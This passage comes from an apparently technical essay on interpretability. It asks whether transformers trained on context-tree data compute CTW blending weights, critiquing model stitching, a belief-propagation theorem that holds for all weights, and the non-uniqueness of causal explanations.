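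This shortcut would be harder with a context-tree predictor, which must output a different probability distribution at almost every position rather than one of a fixed set of labels. But another shortcut is possible if a constructed layer outputs smoothed frequencies. The connector could then send something close to a finished prediction straight to the output layer, and the receiver's own blending steps would contribute little.

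Stricter forms of stitching can catch some of these cases. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) warns that connectors trained to minimise the task loss can feed the receiver vectors far outside its normal range. It considers fitting the connector to the receiver's own activations instead. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes misleading matches to not checking which input differences each network ignores. For example, a colour classifier treats a red 3 and a red 7 as the same, while a digit classifier doesn't. With context trees, one could check whether a constructed layer and the layer it replaces both distinguish histories with the same proportions but different counts.

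A hybrid such as TF 2-0 is even weaker evidence of similarity than a stitched network, because none of its trained parts comes from an ordinary trained transformer.

### A description that fits all weights

Some descriptions fit a trained network only because they fit every network. Coppola (2026), in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, proves that every transformer with sigmoid feed-forward parts performs a weighted form of belief propagation, whatever its weights. Belief propagation is an algorithm for graphs of uncertain statements, in which each node repeatedly updates its probability using those of its neighbours. If the prior odds are even and two independent pieces of evidence give a statement probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, the combined probability is

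$$\frac{0.8\times0.4}{0.8\times0.4+0.2\times0.6}\approx0.73$$

This is the same as adding the log odds. The weighted form multiplies each log odds by a number and adds a constant.

Coppola's theorem uses the attention weights to define the edges of a graph and the feed-forward weights to define how the nodes combine evidence, rather than starting with a graph that describes the data. One pass through a layer is a round of belief propagation on that graph by construction, and Coppola calls the proof "definitional". Coppola answers the objection that this makes the theorem trivial by arguing that nobody designed transformers to do belief propagation, so the identification is a discovery.

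Coppola's description of sigmoid transformers as performing belief propagation may well be a useful way to think about the architecture, but it can't show what a particular model has learned. Because the description is true for all weights, no measurement of a trained model can count as evidence for it. For example, if we replace the weights of a sigmoid transformer that predicts context trees almost optimally with random ones, it still performs belief propagation in Coppola's sense but can no longer predict context trees. Chedid's description of attention weights as posterior probabilities has the same limitation.

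Under Coppola's more specific uniqueness theorem, a sigmoid transformer that computes exact posteriors for all inputs on a graph specified in advance must combine evidence with weights of one and no added constant, and its attention must pick out the right neighbours. These requirements exclude nearly all weights. However, the theorem doesn't apply to a network trained on context trees, because the network's predictions are only approximately right and its input doesn't specify a graph.

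Coppola also trained a small transformer on graphs with two variables. Its posteriors had an average error below 0.001 on new graphs, which Coppola takes as confirmation that gradient descent finds the weights for belief propagation. But the reported errors measure only the outputs, so they show that a transformer can learn to produce these posteriors, but not which steps it uses.

### Limits on depth, heads and maps

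One reply is that real networks can't implement every conceivable algorithm. *What One Cannot, Two Can* points out that a one-layer transformer can't learn even first-order chains in context unless it is exponentially large. For context trees with $D=5$, the two-layer and four-layer networks have too few layers for the $(D+2)$-layer construction and too few heads for the two-layer construction.

These limits rule out two explicit candidates but don't identify the blending rule. An approximation of CTW and the simpler rule from the small case can use the same heads and the same counts. They differ only in the function the feed-forward part computes, and a moderately wide feed-forward part can compute either.

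Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this either. In the experiments by Méloux and colleagues, neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example of two minimal explanations that a symmetry of the model maps onto each other, so no criterion that respects the symmetry can choose between them. For context trees, choosing the simplest explanation could even give the wrong rule. The simpler blend is a one-line formula, but training rewards lower loss, and a network with spare capacity may well learn something closer to CTW.

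Restricting the map from activations to variables helps more, although the right restriction isn't obvious. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no pretrained large language model was known to store a causal variable non-linearly, but that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. A context-tree network might store the logarithm of a count, which a linear search for the count itself could miss. The paper argues that the maps we allow should depend on what we want the explanation for.

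With context trees, one can at least test a map thoroughly, because exact values of every candidate variable are available for any number of new sequences. One could fit a linear map for CTW's sibling values on some trees and test it on others, then fit the same kind of map to an untrained network and to a rival rule's variables. If interventions worked well only for CTW's variables in the trained network, that would be good evidence against the rival rule.

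Restricting the map to the vector at the last position would also help. A sequence of 1,536 symbols from a three-symbol alphabet can contain up to about 2,435 bits, while 128 numbers with 16 bits each can store only 2,048. At that precision, the vector can't preserve every possible sequence, so one of the assumptions behind the theorem by Sutter and colleagues fails. This doesn't make a flexible map safe, because the vector can still contain enough information to calculate the counts.

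### Explanations at a coarser level

Another reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation only has to help predict and control a network's behaviour. They compare this with classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

CTW has two such formulations. The transformer construction uses log ratios of successive blending weights, while the version by Papageorgiou and Kontoyiannis uses the probability of stopping at each node. Suppose the weights for suffix lengths 0, 1 and 2 are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The probability of stopping at length 1, after reaching it, is then 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. Doubling it to 0.75 changes the weights to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. In the transformer's formulation, the same change takes the ratio between the last two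 weights from 5/3 to 1/3. If the other ratio stays fixed, the weights become 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17.

The two versions produce the same output for every input, but an intervention could in principle tell them apart. For most purposes there would be no reason to do so, because either version would justify the claim that the network computes CTW's blending weights.

An even coarser claim is that a trained transformer collects statistics for several suffix lengths and gives more weight to longer suffixes when the counts support them. This is compatible with CTW and many approximations to it, and it explains why withholding the counts made the hybrids worse. But it is too coarse to predict how the network would respond to a change in what followed a sibling context, or how quickly it would adapt if the source changed halfway through a sequence.

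A coarse explanation still needs evidence from the trained network. If the claim about suffix lengths is right, disabling the heads that match the longest suffixes should move the predictions closer to those based on shorter suffixes. Reducing the network's internal estimate of the counts should have a similar effect when the evidence favours a long suffix.

Repeating these tests on networks from several training runs would be important. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that for addition with wrap-around, as on a clock face, small changes in the training settings or initial weights can lead networks to learn qualitatively different algorithms. Context-tree networks might also calculate their blending weights differently from one run to the next, even if they all collect statistics for the same suffix lengths.
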